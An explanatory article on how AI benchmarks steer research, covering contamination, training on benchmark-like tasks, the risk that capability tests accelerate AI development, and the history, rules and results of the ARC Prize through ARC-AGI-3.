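# Benchmarks designed to steer AI research, and the risk that they speed up what they measure

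## How a benchmark influences what AI developers build

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, computer programs to repair, or pieces of office work. Because people in AI pay close attention to the scores, several organisations have built benchmarks to draw researchers towards a neglected problem or to warn the public and governments about what AI can do. Developers can train their systems to do better on either kind, so a test built for safety may speed up the development of the abilities it was meant to measure. People who work on AI risk disagree about how often that happens and how much it matters.

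### What a benchmark consists of

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) repeats the definition that academics usually cite, in which a benchmark is a dataset plus a metric that together represent some task or ability. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines more specific terms. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a condition for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, marks the attempt. Many newer benchmarks test AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can carry out a task over many steps. In these benchmarks, the score measures the model and its tools together.

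SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of AI programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before a human fixed it, and has to write a change without seeing the tests that will check it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed; the rest already pass and should continue to do so. The model solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of the 500 problems it solves.

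Even a rule this simple leaves testers a choice, because a model's output varies from run to run. If an agent solves a task three times in four, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, and in all three about 42% of the time. Its score could therefore be 98, 75 or 42, depending on whether testers require one success in three attempts, average the attempts, or require all three to succeed.

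Readers also need reference points to interpret a score. *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide drafted in 2022 by staff at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advises benchmark makers to give a clear floor and ceiling and to report how well humans and random guessing do. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The ceiling can be well below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found that 59.4% of them had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so the highest score a model could fairly earn is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

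Benchmark makers usually publish some of the tasks so that researchers can work on them, and many keep the rest private. A hold-out set consists of tasks or solutions that a developer does not receive, so that someone can check its scores independently. Developers sometimes set aside hold-out sets for themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open language models, reports that the team set aside four benchmarks and did not run its model on them until release.

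### From a score to a research decision

Researchers tend to pick problems on which progress can be scored. The Center for AI Safety guide begins with "Metrics drive the ML [machine learning] field," and much of its advice is about attracting researchers. It recommends reporting one headline figure, writing software that others can run without much training, and starting with tasks on which current systems do badly, since researchers who see a score of 90% will assume there is little left to do. The lack of a benchmark may discourage work on a problem. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems remain unable to learn continually over long periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it, though this is conjecture and would be hard to test. To work on a problem through a benchmark, researchers need some of the tasks to practise on and a way to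 get their systems scored, but they don't need access to the private tasks.

Inside a company, developers use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that they may run benchmarks regularly during development as a cheap and quick way to find a model's weaknesses. Benchmark results can have a large effect on the finished model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes how its developers compared candidate mixes of training data by predicting how a model trained on each would score on 13 well-known benchmarks. A mix heavy in web pages had the best predicted score on 11 of them, and the developers kept its general balance, with adjustments, for most of the models they built. Benchmarks can influence a model in this way even if none of their questions enter its training data. Two of the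 13 benchmarks that guided this choice are among the four that the *Olmo 3* team set aside as an independent check on its own model.

For this kind of selection, a developer needs the tasks, or at least permission to run its models on them repeatedly. Published scores help less, because a company can learn from a leaderboard that it lags its rivals at programming, but not which of its own ten draft models is best.

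Developers can also train on the tasks, or on copies of them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model so that successful approaches become more likely. A set of tasks with such a grader is called a reinforcement learning environment. It has the same parts as a benchmark, but its scores are used to train the model rather than to report its performance. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found a growing industry that sells these environments to AI companies, mostly at $200 to $2,000 per task. An employee of one seller estimated that there were 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarking. Software repair environments similar to SWE-bench Verified are a common product, and one firm has offered bounties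 for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

The two products even need tasks of similar difficulty. Several interviewees wanted tasks that current models solve at least 2% or 3% of the time, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Anthropic likewise recommends that a new capability test start with a low pass rate, to give developers "a hill to climb". Any benchmark or kind of task that developers deliberately try to improve on in these ways is a training target. Developers need access to the tasks to copy them, but only a good description and a few samples to imitate them, so a private test set is not much of an obstacle.

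Benchmarks also influence developers through advertising. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of leading new models, and a company that expects to publish a score has a reason to raise it before launch. Readers of the announcement need only the score, not the test itself, but someone must be able to run the test on the company's model.

Investors and governments mostly follow the trend in benchmark scores and never see the tasks. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that benchmarks can shape how people perceive AI progress and can inform research priorities and investment cycles, and *The Benchmark Trap* lists regulators and journalists among those who rely on them. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay, *2026*, that cites the nonprofit METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete and calls the performance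 of such agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Because this influence requires only published scores, keeping the tasks private would not prevent it. Doing so might even increase it, since investors have more reason to trust a score that nobody could have inflated.

### Training on the test, training on similar tasks, and encouragement

To separate these effects, suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, each a faulty spreadsheet to repair. Its makers publish 100 with answers and keep 100 private. Professional accountants repair 90 out of 100. A company tries its model on both halves, and also on 100 faulty spreadsheets from its own finance department, which nobody made for a test.

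| What the company does | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Finance department's spreadsheets solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Trains on the 100 public tasks and their answers | 95 | 42 | 41 |
| Trains on 5,000 new spreadsheets in the same style | 72 | 70 | 55 |
| Does neither, and tests next year's model, built on the usual budget | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Does neither, but the score of 40 persuades it to double its budget; tests next year's model | 65 | 65 | 65 |

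Training on the test items has raised the public score to 95 and taught the model almost nothing else. This is called contamination, which happens when benchmark tasks or answers get into the training data, often by accident, because developers collect text from the same internet where people post benchmarks. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained dozens of small language models on data containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, steeply at around 100, while further training on fresh text reduced the gain. OpenAI found contamination in commercial models too. It probed three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

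A hold-out set exposes this sort of inflation, since 95 on the public half and 42 on the private half cannot both be the model's real level. It does not expose training on similar tasks, which raises the private score along with the public one. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify the ways a score can mislead by the precaution each one defeats, and conclude that a private test set protects only against direct leakage of the items. A model can still know the pattern of the tasks well enough to solve them without the reasoning they were supposed to require. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test. The researchers propose testing for familiarity by changing names and numbers, or adding irrelevant clauses, and seeing whether the score holds.

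Some developers check whether their training tasks copy benchmark problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test problems, including those of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work such as building software from source code. This is a sensible guard against reused or paraphrased questions, but it cannot show how much of a higher score comes from practice at the same kind of work, which the training tasks were meant to provide.

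Such practice can have a large effect. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of computing power in training, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on tasks of each type, both gaps shrank to about half a point. They also rewrote two other benchmarks, on which the newer models had shown no advantage, in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models then did better, which familiarity with the format could explain far more easily than memorised answers could.

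Training on similar tasks can teach a model real skills. Getting used to multiple-choice questions teaches it little, but these models were fairly small and came before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model that has practised on thousands of software repairs may well be better at repairing software. Barber and Denain write that training on coding tasks has already shown gains, though one of their interviewees thought that mathematics tasks carry over less well to other abilities. The most important figure in the table is in the last column, which rose from 40 to 55, but real benchmarks seldom include such a column.

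When a benchmark only encourages a developer to invest more, the current score is unaffected. The company in the example spent more after seeing a promising result, but it didn't train on anything that resembled the benchmark. A year later, its model is better at everything in the table, and the improvement is genuine. The model scores 65, when it would have scored 55 without the benchmark or its publication. That ten-point difference is acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities arrive earlier than they otherwise would have. In practice, nobody can observe the lower score.

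### Benchmarks as a lever

If scores affect what people work on, then anyone who writes a popular benchmark has some influence over AI research. In *Race to the Top*, Duan (2022) proposed that people worried about AI safety use this influence deliberately. Duan argued that benchmarks were common in machine learning but still rare in safety research, and that creating them should be a high priority. Researchers compete for the best score on any benchmark their field accepts, so a good test of honesty might lead companies to compete to build honest models. It would also give researchers with no particular interest in safety a professional reason to work on it, and give auditors and regulators something to measure models against. Duan also acknowledged the risk that a truthfulness benchmark might reward models for knowing more, and so speed up AI progress in general.

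Safety benchmarks are no longer rare. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 of them and finds many failures in them. Benchmarks have also been used to steer research on capabilities. The ARC Prize, for example, offers money for progress on abstract puzzles.

The dual-use problem is hard to avoid with a capability benchmark, because the same measurement helps both people who manage AI risk and people who build more capable AI. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) listed arguments on both sides (EV is expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability). The benefits were better forecasts, tools for verifying international treaties, knowing when to sound the alarm and knowing which defences to build. The main drawback was faster AI development. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher,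 has made a cost-benefit case for publishing such measurements. Michael Dickens, replying to the forum post, thought the speed-up was by far the biggest drawback, because visible progress attracts investment and better tests help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Keeping the tasks secret could make it harder for companies to learn from them, but it would not deter investors.

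## The ARC Prize: its definition of intelligence, its tasks and its prize rules

The ARC Prize is an annual contest, first held in 2024, that offers money for AI systems that can solve small visual puzzles. The puzzles come from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, then a researcher at Google, ended the paper by saying it would be a success if it could "divert the attention" of some AI researchers from beating humans at tests of skill to building systems with broad, human-like abilities. The prize is a second, much better funded attempt to do this.

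### Why Chollet distrusts tests of skill

Researchers had long measured AI by its skill at particular tasks, especially games. This works for people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A machine may have reached the same skill through methods that don't help it with other tasks. Its developers can write their own understanding of the game into the program, or give it far more practice than a human could ever get. Chollet says developers "buy" skill in these ways, with prior knowledge or with data.

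His extreme example is a program that stores situations it has seen, with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest match. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game and still be little more than a lookup table. His real example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, though it had learned to play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

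Chollet concluded that no fixed task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new tasks. The contest's organisers base their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans. It rejects the popular definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, because that definition measures skill.

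### The definition and its terms

In Chollet's definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, after allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the test departs from the practice. Leaving out some notation, a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in the scope, of

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

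Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as shares of the length of the shortest computer program that performs a task well enough. Priors are the share that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, so training it again on something it has already learned adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. If that second program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task requires no intelligence.

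An invented example shows how the formula penalises skill that comes from built-in knowledge or training. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task whose shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 200 bits of that program, gets 300 from training and has to work out the other 500 itself, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has 600 bits built in by its developers and also gets 300 from training. It has only 100 left to work out, so it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11.

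The scope is the set of tasks that count, weighted by how much each one matters. Chollet recommends tasks that matter to humans, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He therefore thinks "universal" intelligence is the wrong goal and human intelligence is the only sensible standard for now.

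Chollet wanted a definition that would be useful for directing research, and did not claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly. The score on the benchmark that Chollet published with it is instead the percentage of puzzles solved.

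### One puzzle, worked by hand

That benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which its promoters renamed ARC-AGI in 2024. It had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. Each consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, that demonstrate a rule, and usually one further grid to which the solver has to apply it. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, in up to ten colours. An AI system receives them as numbers. ARC Prize's *Official Guide* for contestants includes this very simple specimen, in which 0 is the background and a slash marks the start of a new row:

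| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule that works is to fill the grid with the one colour that isn't background, so the answer to the test is 8 8 / 8 8. The first demonstration also fits the rule "copy the top-left cell everywhere", but the second rules that out because its top-left cell is 0 and its output is all 4s. "Fill the grid with whatever colour appears in the left-hand column" fits all three demonstrations but fails on the test, where the left-hand column is empty. A solver that had only stored the examples couldn't look up the answer, because neither the colour 8 nor the bottom-right position appeared in the demonstrations.

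Scoring is all or nothing. An answer of 8 8 / 8 0 has three of its four cells right but earns zero, as does a correct pattern in a grid of the wrong size. Chollet's paper allowed three attempts at each test grid, and the prize guide allows two. Guessing is very unlikely to work even on this small grid, because four cells can be coloured in 10,000 ways. With partial credit, a system could earn marks on many larger puzzles by returning the input unchanged, because much of it reappears in the output.

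Most of the puzzles are harder than this one. In some, the solver has to complete a symmetrical pattern, extend a line that bounces off an obstacle, or find the shape that appears most often.

People bring knowledge to such puzzles, and Chollet tried to require only what humans have innately. He relied on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which lists four kinds: knowledge that objects hold together and persist; knowledge that some things act towards goals; knowledge of small numbers and simple arithmetic; and knowledge of basic geometry, such as inside and outside. ARC contains no words, arrows or pictures of cats, because a solver who had learned such symbols would have an advantage over one who hadn't. If humans and machines begin with the same knowledge and see the same few examples, a difference in their scores should reflect how well they learn.

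It is uncertain how closely the puzzles keep to this, and Chollet listed that uncertainty among ARC's weaknesses. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, an interview released on the day the prize launched, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that people recognise a ball bouncing off a wall partly because they have played games like Pong. Chollet replied that bouncing counts as core knowledge, but he also said that people acquire most core knowledge through experience in their first three or four years. That standard is looser than innateness and makes the comparison between people and machines less exact.

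Chollet also conceded that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and that some unintelligent shortcut might solve the puzzles. The best systems have now nearly saturated the original set, but the doubt remains. *PotARCin* (2026) uses that set to examine whether a system that draws the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

### A prize to redirect research

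Mike Knoop, co-founder of the automation company Zapier, came back to ARC in the early 2020s expecting to find it solved, but the best score was still about a third. Very few of the AI researchers he asked had heard of it. In the interview with Patel, Chollet said that a benchmark becomes popular after one group makes a breakthrough on it and others try to beat them, and that ARC had been too hard for that to happen. Prize money could draw attention to it without a breakthrough.

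The contest launched in June 2024 with three goals: to get more people working on frontier AGI research, to popularise an objective measure of progress, and to solve the benchmark and learn something about intelligence (ARC Prize, 2024). The contestants' guide is more direct about steering research. It states that the purpose is to "redirect more AI research focus" towards designs that might lead to AGI, and to stop breakthroughs from remaining trade secrets.

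This came from a belief that large language models had pulled the field in the wrong direction. Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had delayed AGI by "probably like 5-10 years", because leading companies had followed it in no longer publishing their research, and because excitement over language models had drawn in people and money that could have gone to other ideas. He said progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, when a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they explored more directions. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling language models "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end".

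The secrecy was real. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 contained no technical details, as the launch announcement points out. The estimate of five to ten years has much less support. Chollet gave it in conversation without a calculation, and it depends on how fast AI would have advanced without the language-model boom, which nobody can observe. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of surveyed AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That supports his doubts about scaling, but a method can be insufficient by itself without having delayed the field.

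Patel's deeper objection was that larger models learn increasingly general patterns, and so are already some way along the path to human-like learning. As evidence, he said that Google's Gemini 1.5 had used a grammar book and a dictionary to learn to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet supposed that the model was reusing a template from its vast training data. If it could really learn new things, he said, it would do well on ARC, whose puzzles are far simpler. This argument made ARC a test of Chollet's own position, and systems built on language models have since done very well on the original puzzles. He had partly allowed for this, since he expected the winning method to combine language models with a search through possible programs, but their success is hard to reconcile with calling them an off-ramp.

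### What each rule was for

The prize pool was a little over $1 million, including $500,000 for reaching 85% on 100 private puzzles. Knoop expected that to take years, so the organisers also offered $100,000 in annual progress prizes, half for the highest scores and half for the paper that best explained its method.

To collect any of the prize money, winners had to publish their work for anyone to use. Knoop told Patel that contestants usually keep their methods to themselves. In a contest lasting several years, that would leave every team working alone, so the organizers planned to pay out each November, share the best ideas over the winter and start the next round from those ideas. If a company beat the benchmark in secret, the grand prize would stay open until somebody reproduced the result in public.

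The organisers kept the test puzzles private so that contestants would have to build systems that could work out a rule for themselves. Otherwise a developer could solve the puzzles and write the solutions into a program, and the score would measure the developer's intelligence. Entries also ran without internet access, so that they could not leak the puzzles or get outside help. This excluded the leading commercial models, which run on their owners' computers. A LessWrong post, *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI*, objected that the contest therefore tested what open-source developers could achieve and could not show whether any AI was general. The organisers responded with a separate leaderboard, described in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. It offered no prizes, but it allowed commercial models and set no limit on computing power beyond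 a $10,000 cost cap.

The limit on computing power drew the most complaints. Each entry had 12 hours on a single P100, an ageing graphics chip, which allowed about seven minutes per puzzle. The organisers argued that a data centre could solve ARC by trying enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, and they wanted researchers to look for more efficient methods. In an update the day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) defended the limit by quoting Chollet's definition of intelligence. The limit doesn't quite match that definition, which divides by the priors and experience a system acquires before the test, because it restricts only the computing done during the test. A team could train beforehand on millions of imitation puzzles, as the leading entry at the prize's launch had done. Chollet told Patel that trying to anticipate the test this way defeated its purpose, but keeping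 the puzzles private could not prevent it, as with any hold-out set.

The 85% threshold had the weakest basis. The organisers first presented it as the average human score, then admitted within a day that the studies behind it had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. They called the figure "somewhat arbitrary" but said it was high enough to count as solving the benchmark and low enough to allow for faulty puzzles. Their guide later cited a New York University study in which typical online workers averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles, so the target was well above ordinary human performance.

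The reward for explaining a solution has since grown. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets out the 2026 rules for a harder successor to the original benchmark. Judges award the grand prize to a written account of a solution, which they score on six criteria. Reaching 85% on the benchmark earns a separate bonus of $150,000.

### Acceleration as the aim

The ARC Prize's founders want it to accelerate AI research, whereas for most capability benchmarks acceleration is a possible side effect that the makers have to defend or deny. "The goal is to accelerate progress towards AGI," Chollet told Patel, and ARC Prize's *A North Star for AGI* says the foundation that now runs the contest is dedicated to the same goal. When Knoop and Chollet set up the foundation, ARC Prize (2025) quoted them as saying that, unlike most makers of frontier benchmarks, they were not trying to measure AI risk.

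The ARC Prize's organizers argue that today's AI can only go as far as the humans guiding it, while AGI could invent and discover alongside them. They believe that reaching AGI requires new ideas, which come faster when many people can build on each other's work. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, grew out of several years of published research on machine translation by different teams. They also argue that open research would spread the benefits between small and large companies. They say that any AGI would be able to solve ARC, but that solving it would not be enough for AGI. In the launch announcement, they complained that regulators were considering "roadblocks" on the mistaken assumption that AGI was imminent.

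People who think this aim is unsafe point out that nobody yet has a reliable way to make a very capable AI system do what its developers intend. If AGI arrives sooner, researchers have less time to find one and governments have less time to prepare. The ARC Prize sets out to cause the speed-up that Michael Dickens fears from capability benchmarks in general. The requirement to publish adds to the danger, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is in the public domain, and careless or malicious developers can use it as easily as anyone else. Even Chollet's definition gives some cause for concern, because it favours systems that can handle situations their developers did not foresee, and developers cannot have tested how a system behaves in those situations.

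How much harm the prize could do depends partly on whether its founders are right that AGI requires new ideas. If scaling up language models is enough, a contest that draws people into other research may make little difference. If new ideas are needed and the prize brings them out, it shortens the time available for safety work, and the five to ten years that Chollet thinks the field lost would look like useful extra time. In reply, the founders would have to argue that AGI is still distant or that openness makes it safer. The launch announcement rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, but it defended openness only as a way to speed up research and share its benefits, and did not discuss what a dangerous system might do.

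## What researchers and companies did in response to ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has gone through three versions, and AI systems have come close to solving all of them, faster each time. This took about five years for the first version and about twenty months for the second. On the third, the best score rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, though only in one of the organisers' two set-ups. Contestants invented some unusual methods, many of them small and cheap. Large language models got the highest scores, although the founders had hoped to draw researchers away from them.

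### The contests of 2020 to 2024

The first contest ran in early 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, with a prize of $20,000. According to TechTalks, Chollet wrote at the time that he did not expect anyone to solve ARC fully within ten years, but that a program could already solve part of it by searching for rules. The winning program did this by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one turned every demonstration input into its matching output. It scored about 20%, while no neural network scored above 1%.

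Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) later found in *ARC Prize 2024* that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all by some form of brute force. Blind search, which Chollet considered unintelligent, could therefore solve about half the test. Progress was still slow, and after two more contests the best score at the end of 2023 was 33%.

The first ARC Prize, in 2024, offered more than fifty times as much money. A team called MindsAI raised the top score to 55.5% but gave up its prize by keeping its method secret. The ARChitects, who published their method, won with 53.5%. Most of the leading entries that year relied on program search, test-time training or both.

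Program search had improved because language models could now write the programs. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them all on the demonstrations, had the model debug the most promising failures, and took his answer from programs that got every demonstration right. For the example puzzle in the previous section, such a program would find the one colour that isn't background and fill the grid with it. Greenblatt scored 43% on a leaderboard that allowed commercial models. But Chollet and his co-organisers estimated that reaching 85% with this approach would take about 100 million programs per puzzle, and millions of dollars of computing for 100 puzzles.

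Test-time training changes the model itself. Developers normally finish training a language model before anyone uses it, but here the model trains briefly on each new puzzle's demonstrations before answering. Three demonstrations are too few to train on, so contestants make more, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. The ARChitects then chose the answer that stayed most stable across such variants. No system that predicted the output grid directly scored above 11% without this extra training.

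*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), by Ekin Akyürek's team, describes a similar system that scored 47.5% on hidden puzzles. An earlier neural network could solve only 42.2% of the puzzles that a program-writing model had solved, and test-time training raised that share to 73.5%.

Both methods started from pretrained language models, and test-time training also needed many puzzles resembling ARC's. To supply them, researchers released a public collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks and a generator that produces endless new examples of the 400 original training puzzles. The contest was meant to reward systems that need little practice, but it led people to produce large amounts of practice material, which large companies could also use.

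### OpenAI's o3

Chollet and his co-organisers took the unclaimed prize as strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist. Their report described the contest as of 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers).

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles with six attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The six-attempt run cost about $27 a puzzle and the 1,024-attempt run about $4,560, while people did the same work for roughly $5. The dollar figures for o3 are uncertain because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. In March 2025 ARC Prize put the six-attempt run at $200 a puzzle, and it later recalculated using another model's prices.

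OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. This broke no rule, since the organisers publish those puzzles for training and the test puzzles were different. OpenAI staff said that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company had done no ARC-specific work. But ARC Prize had no version trained without the puzzles to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much they had helped.

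The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not directly trained on ARC, though ARC Prize thought its training data probably included some of the puzzles from the web. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. The earlier version had scored 75.7%, but the drop cannot be attributed solely to the lack of ARC training, because OpenAI had also given the released version less computing power and tuned it for chat. Its 53% was still about ten times GPT-4o's score, and most of that gain must have come from something other than direct training on ARC puzzles.

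Contestants were not far behind OpenAI, and the first version of the benchmark was close to saturation even without OpenAI's result. ARC Prize noted in the same announcement that a large combination of Kaggle entries that used little compute could by then score 81% on the private puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the small models

The organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The puzzles looked the same, but they had removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved and written new ones around the weaknesses of reasoning models, such as difficulty applying several interacting rules at once. They checked that at least two people had solved each puzzle. The average tester solved 60%, so the organisers' usual description of the puzzles as "easy for humans" is generous. The figures below come from the ARC Prize (2025) launch announcement, its April test of o3 and its December review (ARC Prize,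 2025).

| System | When reported | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human tester | March 2025 | 60% | $17 |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | March 2025 | 3% | $0.25 |
| OpenAI's released o3, medium setting | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | December 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
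| Gemini 3 Pro with software from the company Poetiq | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq's software makes the model check and revise its answers many times, which explains the price. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won by building on the ARChitects' test-time training and using many synthetic puzzles as practice material.

The judges of the paper prizes rewarded more unusual ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 4 billion in NVARC's model. The network stores a draft answer and a separate working memory. In each round, it updates the working memory several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses that memory to revise the draft. It outputs the answer after up to 16 rounds. The model learned only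 from puzzles, without the usual training on internet text, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a co-author, creates a new network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, starting from random values. It then adjusts the network for about 20 minutes on a single gaming graphics card to find the shortest description of that puzzle. A description that includes the puzzle's rule can be shorter than one that lists every cell, so this search tends to find the rule, and the network can then fill in the missing grid. CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this may be a better result than o3's 87.5%, because the network started with so little.

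Others have continued this work. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in 90 minutes on one graphics card. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short, readable rules and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's entry, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This is the kind of research the founders had asked for. But the tiny networks can do little besides solve puzzles, and it is too early to know whether the ideas behind them will be useful in general-purpose systems.

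The companies' models had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's written reasoning referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and his colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, though they couldn't tell whether Google had included it on purpose. Google could plausibly have included it by accident, because ARC puzzles and discussions of them are widespread online.

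### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could beat the first two versions despite the private test sets. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has trained on so many kinds of puzzle that a hidden one is unlikely to look new. The organisers believe something like this happened, by design or by accident. For the third version, they made the private tasks different from the public ones and published only 25 of the 135 tasks.

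The tasks are now small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, which get harder and require the player to combine what they learned earlier. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

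The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI system takes compared with a typical successful human. If the human needs 10 actions and the system takes 20, the ratio is one half, which the organisers square to give a quarter of the credit. At 100 actions the system gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. A system that matches humans on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼) ÷ 15, or about 47%. Time spent thinking does not affect the score. The formula penalises trial and error, which makes it closer to Chollet's definition than the old measure, the percentage of puzzles solved.

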